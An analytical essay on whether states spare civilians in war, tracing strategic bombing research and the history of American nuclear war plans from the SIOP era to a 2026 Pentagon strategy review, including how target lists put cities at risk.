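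Still, the findings suggest that states did not reliably spare civilians when they had other targets, and that hatred was not the main difference between wars in which they killed many civilians and wars in which they killed few. Valentino and colleagues argue that leaders attacked civilians to force an early surrender or to damage the enemy's war production. In the exchange model, that means λ changes with the state of the war. A government that starts with λ near zero can have a positive λ after two years of stalemate, even under the same leader.

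### Does killing civilians win concessions?

The political scientist Robert Pape compared 33 strategic bombing campaigns in *Bombing to Win* (1996). He distinguished punishment from *denial*, wrecking an enemy's ability to carry out its military plans. Pape concluded that denial sometimes forced concessions and that punishment with conventional bombs almost never did. Modern states can absorb a lot of suffering when they care about what they are fighting for. People under bombardment also tend to blame the attacker, and those who blame their own government are usually too busy surviving to overthrow it. In 2001, Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter found a similar result when they statistically tested attempts at coercion from the air between 1917 and 1999. Attempts succeeded more often when the target's armed forces were vulnerable, but how vulnerable its civilians were made no difference.

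Germany fits this pattern, since its government fought on until Allied armies had overrun most of the country. Japan is harder to judge because it surrendered within days of the two atomic bombs, but the Soviet Union declared war on it in the same week, and the American blockade had already cut off most of its imports. Byun and Carson note that Pape and Ward Wilson both thought the atomic bombs were probably not decisive. Other historians give them much more weight. Japan's leaders had carried on after the burning of more than 60 cities, which suggests that losing two more would not have been enough by itself. But they had never faced a weapon that let one aircraft do as much damage as hundreds, and they did not know how many more the Americans had.

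The Netherlands in May 1940 is a stronger example of punishment working. German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, the Germans threatened to do the same to Utrecht, and the Dutch army surrendered. This is close to Schelling's account of the power to hurt, because the threat to a city still standing did much to bring about the surrender. But the Dutch had no realistic hope of holding out by then, so the threat may only have hastened their surrender.

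The historical record is also biased. If states bomb civilians mainly when everything else has failed, they use punishment against their most stubborn enemies, and it will look less effective than it is. Lists of bombing campaigns also leave out threats that worked without any bombing. These problems make it hard to say how often punishment could succeed, but they don't support the claim that bombing cities reliably breaks an enemy's will.

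When predicting whether a state will attack civilians, what its leaders believe such attacks will achieve matters more than whether they are right. British leaders had seen London hold out under German bombing, but they still expected bombing to break German morale.

### When states held back

In *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes discusses the American-led campaigns against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, which killed civilians but did not target them. He argues that democracies could win these wars without giving up their principles because the wars were short and one-sided, and he doubts that they would show the same restraint against a stronger enemy.

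A state can hold back a weapon and still show very little restraint in choosing targets. Truman never used atomic bombs in the Korean War, even after China intervened and drove American forces back, but American aircraft destroyed large parts of North Korea's towns and cities with conventional bombs and napalm.

Poison gas in the Second World War is a better comparison for nuclear weapons. Britain and Germany both had large stocks of gas and aircraft that could have dropped it on cities, but neither did. Moral scruples cannot explain Germany's restraint, because it was murdering enormous numbers of people with gas in its death camps. In July 1944, with German flying bombs landing on London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to study the use of gas against German cities. They advised against it, partly because Germany could retaliate in kind. Japan did use gas in China, which could not.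 The contrast suggests that fear of retaliation can protect civilians even when both sides are already killing them in other ways. However, gas was also less useful than its advocates hoped, which made it easier to give up.

India and Pakistan fought a war in the mountains near Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. India ordered its air force not to cross the line dividing Kashmir, even though that made the fighting harder, and neither side attacked the other's cities. The stakes were small and the war lasted less than three months, so Kargil is weak evidence of how either state would act if it feared for its survival.

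### What changes when both sides can retaliate

The largest bombing campaigns were possible partly because the victims could do little in return. By March 1945, Japan could not bomb San Francisco. Germany could still hurt London in 1944, but it could not match the Allied bombing of German cities. In a nuclear war, retaliation might kill more of the attacker's people in an hour than bombing killed in Britain in six years, so the attacker would have a far stronger selfish reason to spare cities.

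Desperation may also develop on a different timescale in a nuclear war. In the data that Valentino and colleagues used, the median war lasted 223 days. The desperation Downes describes takes time to build, as losses mount and leaders give up on easier ways to win. A nuclear exchange could end before that happened, which would favour restraint. But a government might become desperate during a long conventional war and only then use nuclear weapons. Or it might lose several cities in the opening attack and immediately be more desperate than Britain was after two years of war.

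In 1942 Britain's excuse for bombing whole cities was that its aircraft couldn't reliably hit anything smaller. That excuse would no longer hold for a fixed target, because a modern missile can hit a chosen building, and a planner doesn't have to burn a city to be sure of destroying a factory in it. Mobile missiles and submarines are still hard to find.

Officers spent months choosing targets in 1945, and Stimson had time to notice Kyoto on the target list and go back to the president about it. Truman could stop the atomic bombing after two attacks because a third bomb was not yet ready. With thousands of warheads ready to fire, an official who wanted to save a city would have to get it removed from the target list before the war began.

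## Whom did Cold War plans put at risk?

American war plans are the best surviving evidence of where warheads would have landed in a Cold War nuclear war. The main plan from the early 1960s to 2003 was the Single Integrated Operational Plan (*SIOP*). The US government has never declassified a version of it, so historians work from briefings, target studies and official histories. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, obtained many of these through years of requests and appeals. Soviet plans are much less accessible.

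### From cities to airfields

In July 1948, President Truman refused to give the armed services custody of the atomic bombs. David Lilienthal, whose civilian agency held them, wrote in his diary that Truman said the bomb was not a military weapon and was used "to wipe out women and children and unarmed people". The services' plans put such people at risk. TROJAN, the war plan in force in early 1949, assigned 133 atomic bombs to 75 Soviet cities (Burr 2020, *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*).

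A panel led by Air Force general H. R. Harmon doubted that atomic attacks on Soviet cities would win a war. It estimated that even a perfect attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by only 30 to 40 percent. It expected that the Soviet government would neither surrender nor lose control of the population, and that the Soviet army could still seize parts of Western Europe. The panel still wanted to use the bombs early, because it thought nothing else could do such serious damage so quickly. Nuclear counterforce was not yet an alternative, since the Soviet Union did not test its first bomb until August 1949.

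American planners soon had more targets and much bigger bombs. In 1952 the RAND analysts Bernard Brodie, Charles Hitch and Ernst Plesset studied the hydrogen bomb, which the United States was about to test. They concluded that it would amount to national suicide if both sides used many such weapons on cities.

By the mid-1950s the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the Air Force's long-range nuclear bombers, had made Soviet air power its first priority. Its commander, Curtis LeMay, had directed the fire raids on Japan. In a speech that Burr reproduces, LeMay said the public thought fear for cities deterred war, but professional soldiers worried about losing their means of delivering nuclear weapons. He wanted to attack 954 targets immediately, including bomber bases, weapons stores and control centres. LeMay was making the disarming argument, but he drew no conclusion from it about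 sparing cities.

### A target category called "population"

The Strategic Air Command's *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) is the most detailed American target list yet declassified. It runs to about 800 pages, and the National Security Archive published it in 2015. It lists more than 1,100 airfields in the Soviet bloc and more than 1,200 cities, from East Germany to China, and ranks both by priority.

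The plans divided the war into two phases. In the first, Strategic Air Command (SAC) would destroy air power with hydrogen bombs of 1.7 to 9 megatons. Exploding them at ground level would spread heavy fallout over people living nearby. If the fighting continued, SAC would begin the "systematic destruction" of urban and industrial areas with atomic bombs of up to 160 kilotons.

| City | Priority among cities | Aiming points |
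|---|---:|---:|
| Moscow | 1 | 179 |
| Leningrad | 2 | 145 |
| Beijing | 13 | 23 |
| East Berlin | 61 | 91 |

Most of the aiming points were places such as power stations, railway yards and factories, including one in Moscow that made penicillin. But each city also had targets that the planners labelled "population". The exact locations of these population targets remain classified.

The planners did not explain the category. The Archive suggests that it came from an older belief in bombing civilians to break their morale, which the Air Corps Tactical School was teaching in 1940. The category conflicted with the Air Force's own standards, which allowed attacks on military targets that would kill large numbers of civilians nearby but ruled out attacking civilians intentionally. It is the clearest evidence in the declassified record that American planners at one time deliberately targeted civilians.

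The SAC study is weaker evidence of what would have happened in a war. SAC wrote the study to work out how many weapons it would need in 1959, and its officers expected to revise the list. The surviving pages also don't show how many bombs SAC assigned to population targets, because censors removed the numbers.

The order of the two phases would also have made little difference to Muscovites. None of the 12 air bases around Moscow was among the 400 most important, but the city contained an air force headquarters, 7 air force storage areas and 11 sites connected with building airframes. All of these counted as air power, so SAC might have hit Moscow with hydrogen bombs in the first phase. By the cube-root rule for blast, a 9-megaton bomb can wreck about 15 times the area of a 160-kiloton one, other things being equal. An attack on the headquarters could have killed the people whom the planners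 had listed separately as targets for the second phase.

### The first SIOP

By 1959 the Air Force, the Navy and commanders overseas were all planning nuclear strikes, often on the same targets. The Eisenhower administration created a joint staff in Omaha, under the SAC commander, to write one plan for all of them. That plan, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961.

U.S. nuclear planners relied on an official comparison of retaliation against military targets, against cities and industry, and against an "optimum mix" of both. The comparison found shortcomings in the first two options and concluded that the mix should allow the United States to prevail. Eisenhower approved the mix in February 1960. The planners then reduced a list of more than 80,000 possible targets to 3,729 installations, which they could cover with 1,060 aiming points. With enough warning, the United States could send 3,267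 weapons against them.

The briefing that President Kennedy received in September 1961, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961) by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, identified about 800 of the aiming points as military. That count is a poor guide to who would have died, because the plan would also have struck cities. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) describes a Joint Chiefs report from three months earlier. The forces on alert would have struck 199 cities, and the full force would have struck 295, including almost every Soviet city with at least 50,000 people. The Joint Chiefs expected the full attack to kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union, half its population, and 104 million in China. They expected the alert force alone to cause about 80 million Soviet casualties.

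Much of the destruction followed from the damage goals. Planners wanted a 95 percent assurance of destroying any target that directly threatened the United States. If each weapon has a chance *d* of reaching and destroying its target, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of *n* weapons will succeed is

$$1-(1-d)^n$$

Suppose, for illustration, that *d* is 0.6. Two weapons then give an 84 percent chance of destroying the target, three give 94 percent and four give 97 percent. A goal of 75 percent therefore takes two weapons per target, and a goal of 95 percent takes four. The fourth weapon raises the chance of success by less than four percentage points, but it also adds to the fallout on people living downwind.

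The Joint Chiefs estimated that even if the United States struck first, it would severely damage only about 42 percent of Soviet long-range nuclear forces.

Kennedy's briefers told him he could order the military to leave out direct attacks on cities, but they advised against it. They had designed the plan "for execution as a whole", with later bombers flying through gaps that earlier strikes had made in the defences, and they could not rework it quickly. They also argued that weapons held back might not survive for later use, and that the Soviet government might not notice the restraint because so many military targets were near cities. Since fallout and strikes on those targets would kill many millions anyway, they thought sparing cities had "little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure".

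The briefers' objections to Schelling's reasoning rested partly on problems the planners had created. The planners had chosen large ground bursts and put every available weapon into the first attack, so the enemy could hardly be expected to recognise restraint. Sagan, who published the briefing in 1987, drew attention to the plan's rigidity. The briefers argued more convincingly that some Soviet weapons would reach the United States whatever targets it struck, and their own 42 percent estimate supported this.

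Kennedy's staff had doubts too. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a White House study sent to the president's military adviser a week before the briefing, warned that the ideas behind SIOP-62 might not suit the ongoing crisis over West Berlin.

### Why China and Eastern Europe were on the lists

SIOP-62 would have struck China even if China had stayed out of the war. The plan treated the "Sino-Soviet Bloc" as one enemy, as SAC had done in 1956. A likely reason appears in guidance for a later version of the plan, which described attacking cities and industry as a way to secure a favourable balance of power after the war. On that reasoning, a China left undamaged while the Soviet Union and the United States lay in ruins would have been a problem. Fear of Chinese nuclear weapons cannot explain the strikes, since China did not test one until 1964. Soviet bombers might have used Chinese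 airfields, but that would not explain the attacks on Chinese cities.

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst then working on war plans at the Pentagon, objected to the scale of the killing and the lack of alternatives. He estimated that about 600 million people would die within six months of the attack, including people killed by fallout in neighbouring countries. Ellsberg compared this to a hundred Holocausts, according to *The Madness of US Militarism* (2023). He also drafted a memorandum urging selective options and forces held in reserve. The deputy defense secretary sent it to the Joint Chiefs in May 1961.

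General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, objected that the plan would attack China even if China was not fighting. By Ellsberg's account, Shoup was the only general at the briefing who raised this objection. Other commanders complained mostly about excessive damage and fallout.

Planners changed the policy on China slowly. By 1964 the guidance let a president hold back strikes on China, but commanders' delegated authority to retaliate covered both China and the Soviet Union until 1968. In 1971 a full attack on China would have used about 600 weapons. *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options* (Burr, 2005) describes a meeting in August 1973 at which someone mentioned Chinese target categories. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, was then courting Beijing as a partner against Moscow. "What are you talking about?" he asked a general.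 "Is this on paper?" *The Awakening Asian Tiger* (Kristensen, 2015) recounts China's eventual removal from the SIOP, but Burr finds that American planners went on treating China as a target until the early 1980s.

People in Eastern Europe were at risk largely because of where they lived. Bombers on their way to the Soviet Union had to pass Soviet air defences in Poland and other allied states. Under SIOP-62, they would open corridors by bombing the outer defences first and then moving inwards. The plan also included strikes on Soviet airfields in the region, two of which were near Warsaw. The Joint Chiefs expected about 2.6 million casualties in Poland.

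Planners made some effort to limit these deaths. They assumed that people in Eastern Europe were not responsible for their governments and might be friendly to the United States, so they restricted ground bursts there and let the president withhold many of the strikes. But an ordinary order to withhold did not cover strikes on air defences. To withhold those too, the president had to give commanders enough notice to change their plans.

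### McNamara's "no cities" speech

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, wanted a plan closer to Schelling's reasoning. He presented the idea to NATO ministers at a closed meeting in Athens in May 1962, then publicly at the University of Michigan that summer. He said the main military aim in a nuclear war should be "the destruction of the enemy's forces, not of his civilian population". The United States would keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet society if it had to, giving the Soviet government a strong reason to spare American cities.

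The next plan, SIOP-63, took effect in August 1962 and went some way towards this. Planners sorted targets into three tasks: Alpha covered nuclear forces, Bravo other military forces, and Charlie cities and industry. A president could choose among five combinations of these. The guidance for the following version, SIOP-64, left local control centres in major cities off the list of urgent targets for Alpha strikes, to reduce civilian deaths.

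A 1962 Pentagon estimate suggests that not targeting Soviet cities might have prevented only about a fifth of the deaths. The Pentagon expected about 70 million Soviet deaths from a surprise attack on military and urban targets, and 55 million from an attack on military targets alone, using ground bursts. *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (National Security Archive, 2018) gives both figures.

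McNamara soon stopped promoting the policy. According to Krepon's *No Cities*, it drew Soviet scorn and undermined his effort to limit the arsenal. There are far more missile sites, airfields and depots than large cities, and the Air Force could cite each new military target to argue for more warheads. Krepon thinks McNamara ended up with the worst of both approaches, a plan aimed mainly at enemy forces that also covered cities with aiming points.

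### Assured destruction and the actual plan

McNamara needed a standard for deciding when the United States had enough weapons. In September 1963 he told General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that deterrence required a force that could destroy the Soviet Union "as a viable society", which he defined as killing 30 percent of its population and destroying 50 percent of its industrial capacity. Pentagon officials later called the ability to do this even after a Soviet first strike *assured destruction*.

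McNamara used the percentages as a budgeting measure to help decide how many Minuteman missiles to buy. He asked Taylor's staff to consider separately the forces needed for assured destruction, those that would limit damage to the United States, and those needed for a full first strike. He concluded that a full first strike would not be feasible later in the decade, and that buying 250 or 750 missiles beyond the 1,000 he recommended would not much improve the outcome of a war.

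The SIOP never contained an assured-destruction option. Planners kept assigning most of their weapons to military targets, and by 1969 only 11 percent of American strategic forces were assigned to cities and industry. A historian who read only the budget papers would therefore wrongly conclude that the United States planned mainly to destroy cities. But the number of people the attack would kill in cities might be underestimated from the target lists alone.

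The budget language did influence the planners. A June 1964 review of the SIOP guidance raised the possibility of making "population loss" the main measure of success in destroying an enemy society, with only secondary attention to industry. It is unknown whether the planners adopted this.

The same review considered what it would take to destroy China as a viable society. Killing 30 percent of the population, or 212 million people, would have required what the Joint Staff called an exorbitant effort, because 84 percent lived in the countryside. The staff suggested aiming instead to destroy 30 cities, 30 percent of the urban population and half of the country's industrial floor space. The 212 million figure implies a total population of about 707 million, with about 113 million in cities, so the new goal meant killing roughly 34 million people. The staff changed the definition of success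 to suit what the weapons could do, which suggests that the original percentages had no firm basis as a threshold for destroying a society.

### The search for smaller options

President Nixon received his first SIOP briefing a week after taking office in January 1969. That May he took part in an exercise aboard an airborne command post, and his chief of staff noted that he seemed worried about how lightly people talked of millions of deaths. Kissinger called the existing plan a "horror strategy". He doubted that an enemy would believe a threat to carry it out, and said that having only the option of killing 80 million people was "the height of immorality".

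Burr's figures for 1971 show how large the available options were.

| Attack option in 1971 | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strike first: nuclear forces | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Strike first: all military forces | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Strike first: military forces, cities and industry | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliate: all military forces | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliate: military forces, cities and industry | 4,000 | 6,400 |

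Adding cities and industry to the larger first strike on military forces required 700 more weapons and covered 4,300 more installations, about six per weapon. Attacking nuclear forces alone required almost two weapons per installation. Factories and railway yards in a city stand close together, so one explosion can destroy several of them and the homes between them.

A White House committee concluded the same year that American forces could not significantly limit damage to the United States, even though most of the weapons were meant to do so. General Leon Johnson had told Kennedy in 1963 that nothing the United States did could prevent unacceptable damage. Planners kept the disarming strikes after officials had largely lost faith in the main self-interested reason for them, which was to limit damage to the United States.

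In 1972 a Pentagon panel under John Foster, the director of defence research, proposed selective and limited options for nuclear strikes. A president might strike Soviet nuclear forces but hold back the weapons aimed at cities and industry, much as Schelling had wanted. Nixon approved this approach in January 1974, and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger issued detailed guidance that April.

The guidance also made it an official targeting goal to keep the enemy weak after a war that could not be contained. In a major attack, planners were to destroy resources the enemy would need to recover and do at least moderate damage to about 70 percent of the Soviet or Chinese industry that supported war.

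Kissinger presented this as a move away from the "wholesale destruction" of people and industry. Burr comments that Kissinger did not explain what real difference, if any, there was between destroying people and destroying economic structures. The distinction affected how planners chose aiming points, but it would have made little difference to people who lived beside a steelworks. In April 1977, Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, answered a White House question about how many Soviet citizens would die if the United States attacked the population directly. His memorandum, *Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) Targeting Philosophy* (Brown, 1977), contrasted such an attack with current policy, "which targets industry". Brown's staff had to work out the estimates by hand, which suggests that planners did not routinely ask how to kill the most people.

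Some officials doubted that the Soviet Union would recognise a limited attack as limited. SAC's commander, John Meyer, thought it probably would not if the attack involved more than a few missiles, particularly in a crisis. The CIA judged in 1974 that Soviet planners might accept limited nuclear war in Europe but were less likely to accept it between the Soviet and American homelands. A Pentagon study had also found that the main American command centres were too vulnerable or too limited to run such a war. Schelling's argument depended on signals being understood and on commanders surviving.

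The new options were slow to appear in the plan. SIOP-5, which took effect in early 1976, had no limited strikes, even though planners wrote it under the 1974 guidance.

Carter tried again in July 1980 with Presidential Directive 59. He ordered that if the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons, most of the first American response should target military forces and the means of controlling them. Planners also had to prepare strikes on cities, industry and leaders, include options to withhold attacks, and keep a reserve of weapons that could survive a long war. According to the National Security Archive, some of Carter's advisers also hoped for a "look-shoot-look" system, in which commanders would use reconnaissance to find moving Warsaw Pact forces, strike them and then look again.

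President Reagan's 1981 directive, NSDD-13, kept much of this. Its target categories, which Acton quotes, included national leaders and the industrial and economic base of the Soviet Union and its allies. Reagan wanted the option of sparing political and economic targets at first, to give Soviet leaders a reason to settle before those targets were destroyed.

### Proposals to target ethnic Russians

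In the 1970s and 1980s, some American strategists discussed whether to target ethnic Russians in particular. They reasoned that Russians dominated the Soviet government and its missile forces, so killing Russians while sparing other nationalities might break the Soviet Union up into smaller republics.

*Off With Their Heads* describes a briefing at which Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, asked how many Russians would die. He surprised the briefer by specifying "Russian Russians", apparently meaning ethnic Russians rather than all Soviet citizens. The story is second-hand, and asking how many Russians would die is different from ordering officers to kill them.

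The political scientist George Quester criticised such proposals in his 1982 article "Ethnic Targeting". The practical obstacles were severe. In 1979 about 24 million ethnic Russians lived in other Soviet republics, and many members of other nationalities lived in Russian cities. Fallout would have crossed the republics' borders, and an attack might have united the surviving Russians behind their government. Even if such an attack had worked, it would have meant killing people because of their ethnicity, which is very close to the legal definition of genocide.

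No declassified plan is known to have adopted ethnic targeting. The known target categories in the 1974, 1980 and 1981 directives are military, economic and political, and none refers to nationality. Much of the detailed guidance remains secret, so it is possible that someone tried to turn the idea into a target list, but there is no good evidence that anyone did.

### Why plans departed from the strategists' reasoning

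By the early 1960s strategists had explained why a state might spare cities, and several presidents had asked for plans that would let them do so. The plans changed much less than the presidents' orders did. Historians offer several explanations, most of them about how military organisations worked rather than what anyone thought about killing civilians.

One explanation is rivalry between the services. *First Substantive Release of Early SIOP Histories* (Burr 2007) quotes Roy Johnson, an admiral who was deputy director of the planning staff in Omaha from 1961 to 1963. Johnson later said that SAC was never satisfied with destroying a target once, because planning to destroy it several times "created the need for more forces, for a larger budget". He was hardly neutral, since the Navy was competing with SAC for money and had a submarine force that suited a shorter target list. But nobody at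 the time had the job of deciding how many weapons the plan needed. The services bought what they could, and the planners found a target for each weapon.

The historian David Alan Rosenberg argued in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that this process was self-reinforcing. Presidents set broad aims, intelligence officers found more Soviet installations, and planners needed more weapons to destroy them.

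The damage goals had a similar effect. According to the National Security Archive, planners assigned three 80-kiloton weapons to a Russian city the size of Nagasaki, although a single bomb of about 20 kilotons had devastated Nagasaki. Eisenhower reportedly said that the plan frightened the devil out of him, but he approved it. SIOP-62's planners were supposed to ensure at least a 75 percent chance that a weapon would reach each target. They achieved an average of 85 percent, which took more weapons than the order required.

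Phil Walton, a former Minuteman launch officer, defended these numbers in a comment replying to Burr on Unredacted. He called "overkill" a stupid term and said that early missiles and bombers were often not ready to fly, so planners had to assign several to each important target. In the exchange model, too, a planner who gives foreign deaths no weight has a reason to keep adding warheads against a missile that might still be fired. These are reasonable arguments for assigning four weapons to a missile base, but much weaker arguments for assigning three to a medium-sized city.

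The planners also left fire out of their calculations. Lynn Eden showed in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) that the Air Force had learned in the Second World War to measure bomb damage by blast, and that its planners kept doing so for nuclear weapons, although mass fires could destroy a larger area. The RAND analysts had warned in 1952 that a 5-megaton bomb on a city would probably start a firestorm reaching four miles from the explosion. That would cover about 50 square miles, three times the area that burned in Tokyo in March 1945. Because they ignored fire, the planners thought they needed more weapons than they did, and they underestimated how many people those weapons would kill. The Army, the Navy and the commanders in the Atlantic and Pacific asked the planners to count fire and radiation in SIOP-62, but Schlesinger's guidance of 1974 still relied on blast.

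Secrecy made these habits hard to challenge. When Kissinger visited SAC in 1970 to learn about the SIOP, his hosts deliberately withheld parts of the plan. The planning staff worked in Nebraska, far from the officials who wrote the guidance, and its director also commanded SAC, whose bombers and missiles would carry out much of the plan.

Presidents and defense secretaries also failed to follow up on their orders. McNamara said years later that he and the president could have cut back the attack in a crisis, but he admitted that he had never changed the SIOP to give them realistic alternatives. Kristensen and colleagues say that many layers of bureaucracy separate a president from the officers who write the plans, and that the president's intentions can easily get lost between them.

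The result was worst for the city withholds, the options meant to spare Soviet cities. Burr reports that in the early 1980s, civilian leaders believed these options would work, but the attacks would have destroyed the cities anyway. The likely reason is that targets were close together. Leaving out a city's factories does little to protect its people if the plan still includes the headquarters and rail yards next to the factories. A president who chose such an option in order to bargain would have unknowingly killed the people he meant to spare while he negotiated.

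### Later plans and the Cheney review

Civilian officials eventually gained more control. In the mid-1980s Frank Miller, a Pentagon official, assembled a small group that obtained the targeting data and found that the plan contained no truly limited options and no real withholds. With Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's support, the group wrote guidance for a "true cities-withhold" and a new set of limited attacks. Miller's success suggests that officers would follow orders about cities once someone outside the planning staff in Omaha could check the target lists. It also means that the plans of 1961 or 1976 are poor evidence of what planners would have done a decade later.

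But the large attacks remained in the plan. By the time Dick Cheney, defense secretary under George H. W. Bush, was briefed on it, the United States had more than 10,000 warheads ready for use. The briefers marked each strike on a map with a red dot. According to Krepon, forty of the dots were on Kyiv, and many times more were in and around Moscow. A withhold lets a president leave cities out of an attack, but it doesn't reduce the number of weapons aimed at them in the options that include them.

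Cheney approved large cuts in the target list, partly by letting one explosion count against several targets, and the Pentagon then accepted deep reductions in the arsenal. Planners had assigned forty strikes to Kyiv. This did not require an order to kill the city's inhabitants, since each aiming point could have had its own military or industrial justification. Until the review, no senior civilian had looked at all of them together.

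## What do nuclear states say they would hit now?

No nuclear state publishes its target list, so outsiders have to infer current plans from official statements, what each state's weapons can reach and destroy, and what officers and former officials write. The official statements are partly signals to enemies, allies and voters, and a leader could ignore them in a war.

Acton and Panda (2026) argue in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* that all nine nuclear states use their weapons to deter similar kinds of attack, but that only the United States and Russia have pursued the ability to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces. The other seven rely on being able to retaliate, which does not determine what they would hit.

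### The American promise about civilians

In a June 2013 summary of secret guidance from President Obama, the Pentagon told Congress that the United States "will not intentionally target civilian populations or civilian objects". The Arms Control Association's *Falling Short of Prague* describes the changes in that guidance as relatively small. The guidance still required the military to keep significant counterforce capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Puts Obama's Fingerprint on Nuclear Weapons Policy* calls this a reaffirmation of Cold War practice.

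The first Trump administration also rejected countervalue targeting and the intentional targeting of civilians, according to *An Introduction to the 2020 Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy* (Soofer and Costlow, 2022). President Biden issued new guidance in 2024, the fourth revision since the Cold War according to *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump* (Mount and Kristensen, 2024). The public summary of the guidance again said that all nuclear plans must follow the law of armed conflict.

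The National Institute for Public Policy (2022) traces the policy of deliberately avoiding cities back to the mid-1970s. This fairly describes what presidents asked for but poorly describes the plans, since even the options meant to spare Soviet cities in the early 1980s would have destroyed them.

The most recent American plan whose target categories are public dates from 2009. Documents that Hans Kristensen obtained under the Freedom of Information Act list four categories: military forces, the infrastructure for weapons of mass destruction, military and national leaders, and "war-supporting infrastructure". None of these covers civilians, so the "population" targets of 1956 would have no place in such a plan. But many of the other targets from 1956, such as power stations and railway yards, could qualify as war-supporting infrastructure, so a promise not to target civilians could still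 allow strikes on many of the same places.

Present plans seem to include similar targets. Acton and Panda say these plans include the option of striking first at an enemy's nuclear forces, command systems and political leaders. In *Defining U.S. Nuclear Deterrence Policy for an Uncertain World*, Creedon, Edelman and three other former Pentagon officials (2026) argue that the United States should threaten the regime, the secret police and intelligence services, key military forces and the arms industry in both Russia and China. They say American intelligence has reportedly found for fifty years that leaders in Moscow and Beijing value these most. Frank Miller, one of the five, wrote the "true cities-withhold" of the 1980s, yet their list would cover sites in the middle of Moscow, such as the headquarters of Russia's main security service.

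### The Pentagon's 2026 review

In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the Senate that the Trump administration would not conduct a formal nuclear posture review. The administration instead began a smaller, classified review of strategy. On 5 August, Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, described its direction at a conference in Omaha. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) reports that Colby wanted "rational nuclear options" for a regional war and said the review would not be published.

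NBC News reported the same day that the review would put more emphasis on short-range weapons and less on damage limitation. An extract in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 8/6/26* (2026) explains Colby's reasoning. He has long argued that America's adversaries would not believe it would seriously consider launching long-range weapons to wipe out their nuclear forces. In Omaha he was less direct. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that he wanted a plan that did not rest on blowing up the world or on the hope that "We take them out, you know, problem solved". He also came close to accepting that China can retaliate whatever the United States does, which American governments have traditionally refused to acknowledge.

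Little has become public since August. In September Colby told senators in prepared testimony that the Pentagon was increasing the president's options for "deterring or responding effectively to a nuclear contingency" (Klippenstein, 2026, *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*). On 24 November Democratic senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth urging him to drop the plans and calling tactical weapons "the gateway drug to nuclear destruction" (Wilkins, 2026, *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons*). The administration must send Congress a summary of any new employment guidance 60 days before putting it into effect.

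Colby and Correll both said that declaratory policy, meaning what the government says about when it might use nuclear weapons, would not change. That assurance may not cover the 2013 promise about civilians, because the promise appeared in a report on employment guidance, which the review is meant to update. Neither official suggested dropping the promise in the remarks that Liang reports, and the summary for Congress should show whether it remains.

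### What less damage limitation would mean for targets

Damage limitation ties the number of American warheads to the number of enemy launchers. Planners generally assign two warheads to each missile silo, Acton and Panda say, so for an enemy with *S* silos the requirement is

$$W = 2S + R$$

where *R* covers everything else on the list. China has built more than 300 silos since about 2020. Covering 300 would take 600 warheads, a third of the roughly 1,800 that the United States deploys, before planners assigned any to Russia. And an enemy that sees the 600 warheads has a reason to dig more silos. As Panda (2026), in *Logics of Arming*, points out, the argument for having several types of weapon does not depend on the size of the enemy's force in this way. If planners no longer had to cover every silo, the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues,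 there would be no plausible reason to enlarge the arsenal as China's grows.

A regional option that left out the silos would most obviously target an invasion fleet, its ports and the airfields that protect it, rather than cities. In 2022 Colby and a co-author went further and recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and on China's defence industry. That year he favoured strikes on things that "the Chinese government values", preferably ones that also weaken its ability to fight, without provoking massive retaliation (quoted in Arms Control Association, 2026). This is limited retaliation of the kind Powell modelled, with military and industrial targets. But China builds aircraft carriers in Shanghai and fighter aircraft in Chengdu and Shenyang, so a low-yield weapon used on any of the plants there would explode in or near a city of several million people.

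The United States would also still need a reply to an all-out attack. In 2011 Colby, who supported limited options, wrote that they should be backed by retaliatory forces able to destroy an attacker "as a functioning society", a phrase very close to McNamara's "viable society". His article is not present policy, and a government could instead keep the current threat to retaliate against military targets. But a state that gives up on disarming its enemy loses only one reason to aim at silos, and it still has its reasons to threaten cities.

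The target list may change less than the headlines suggest. Panda told Breaking Defense that he expects the United States to keep the ability to limit damage in a war with either Russia or China, but he thinks the administration has postponed the problem of doing so against both at once. Congress, however, has paid to reopen missile tubes on submarines and ordered the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on its silo-based missiles. These steps would make a larger disarming strike possible whatever the review recommends.

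More options might not change what a president does either. About 425 deployed American warheads already have low-yield settings. If these don't impress foreign leaders, Acton and Panda argue, it is probably because those leaders doubt that the president would use them to defend an ally, and extra weapons would only add options that the president could decline to use. Correll counters that a variety of launchers in a region makes an enemy less likely to consider using nuclear weapons there. Neither side has much evidence, since nobody has fought such a war.

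### Russia

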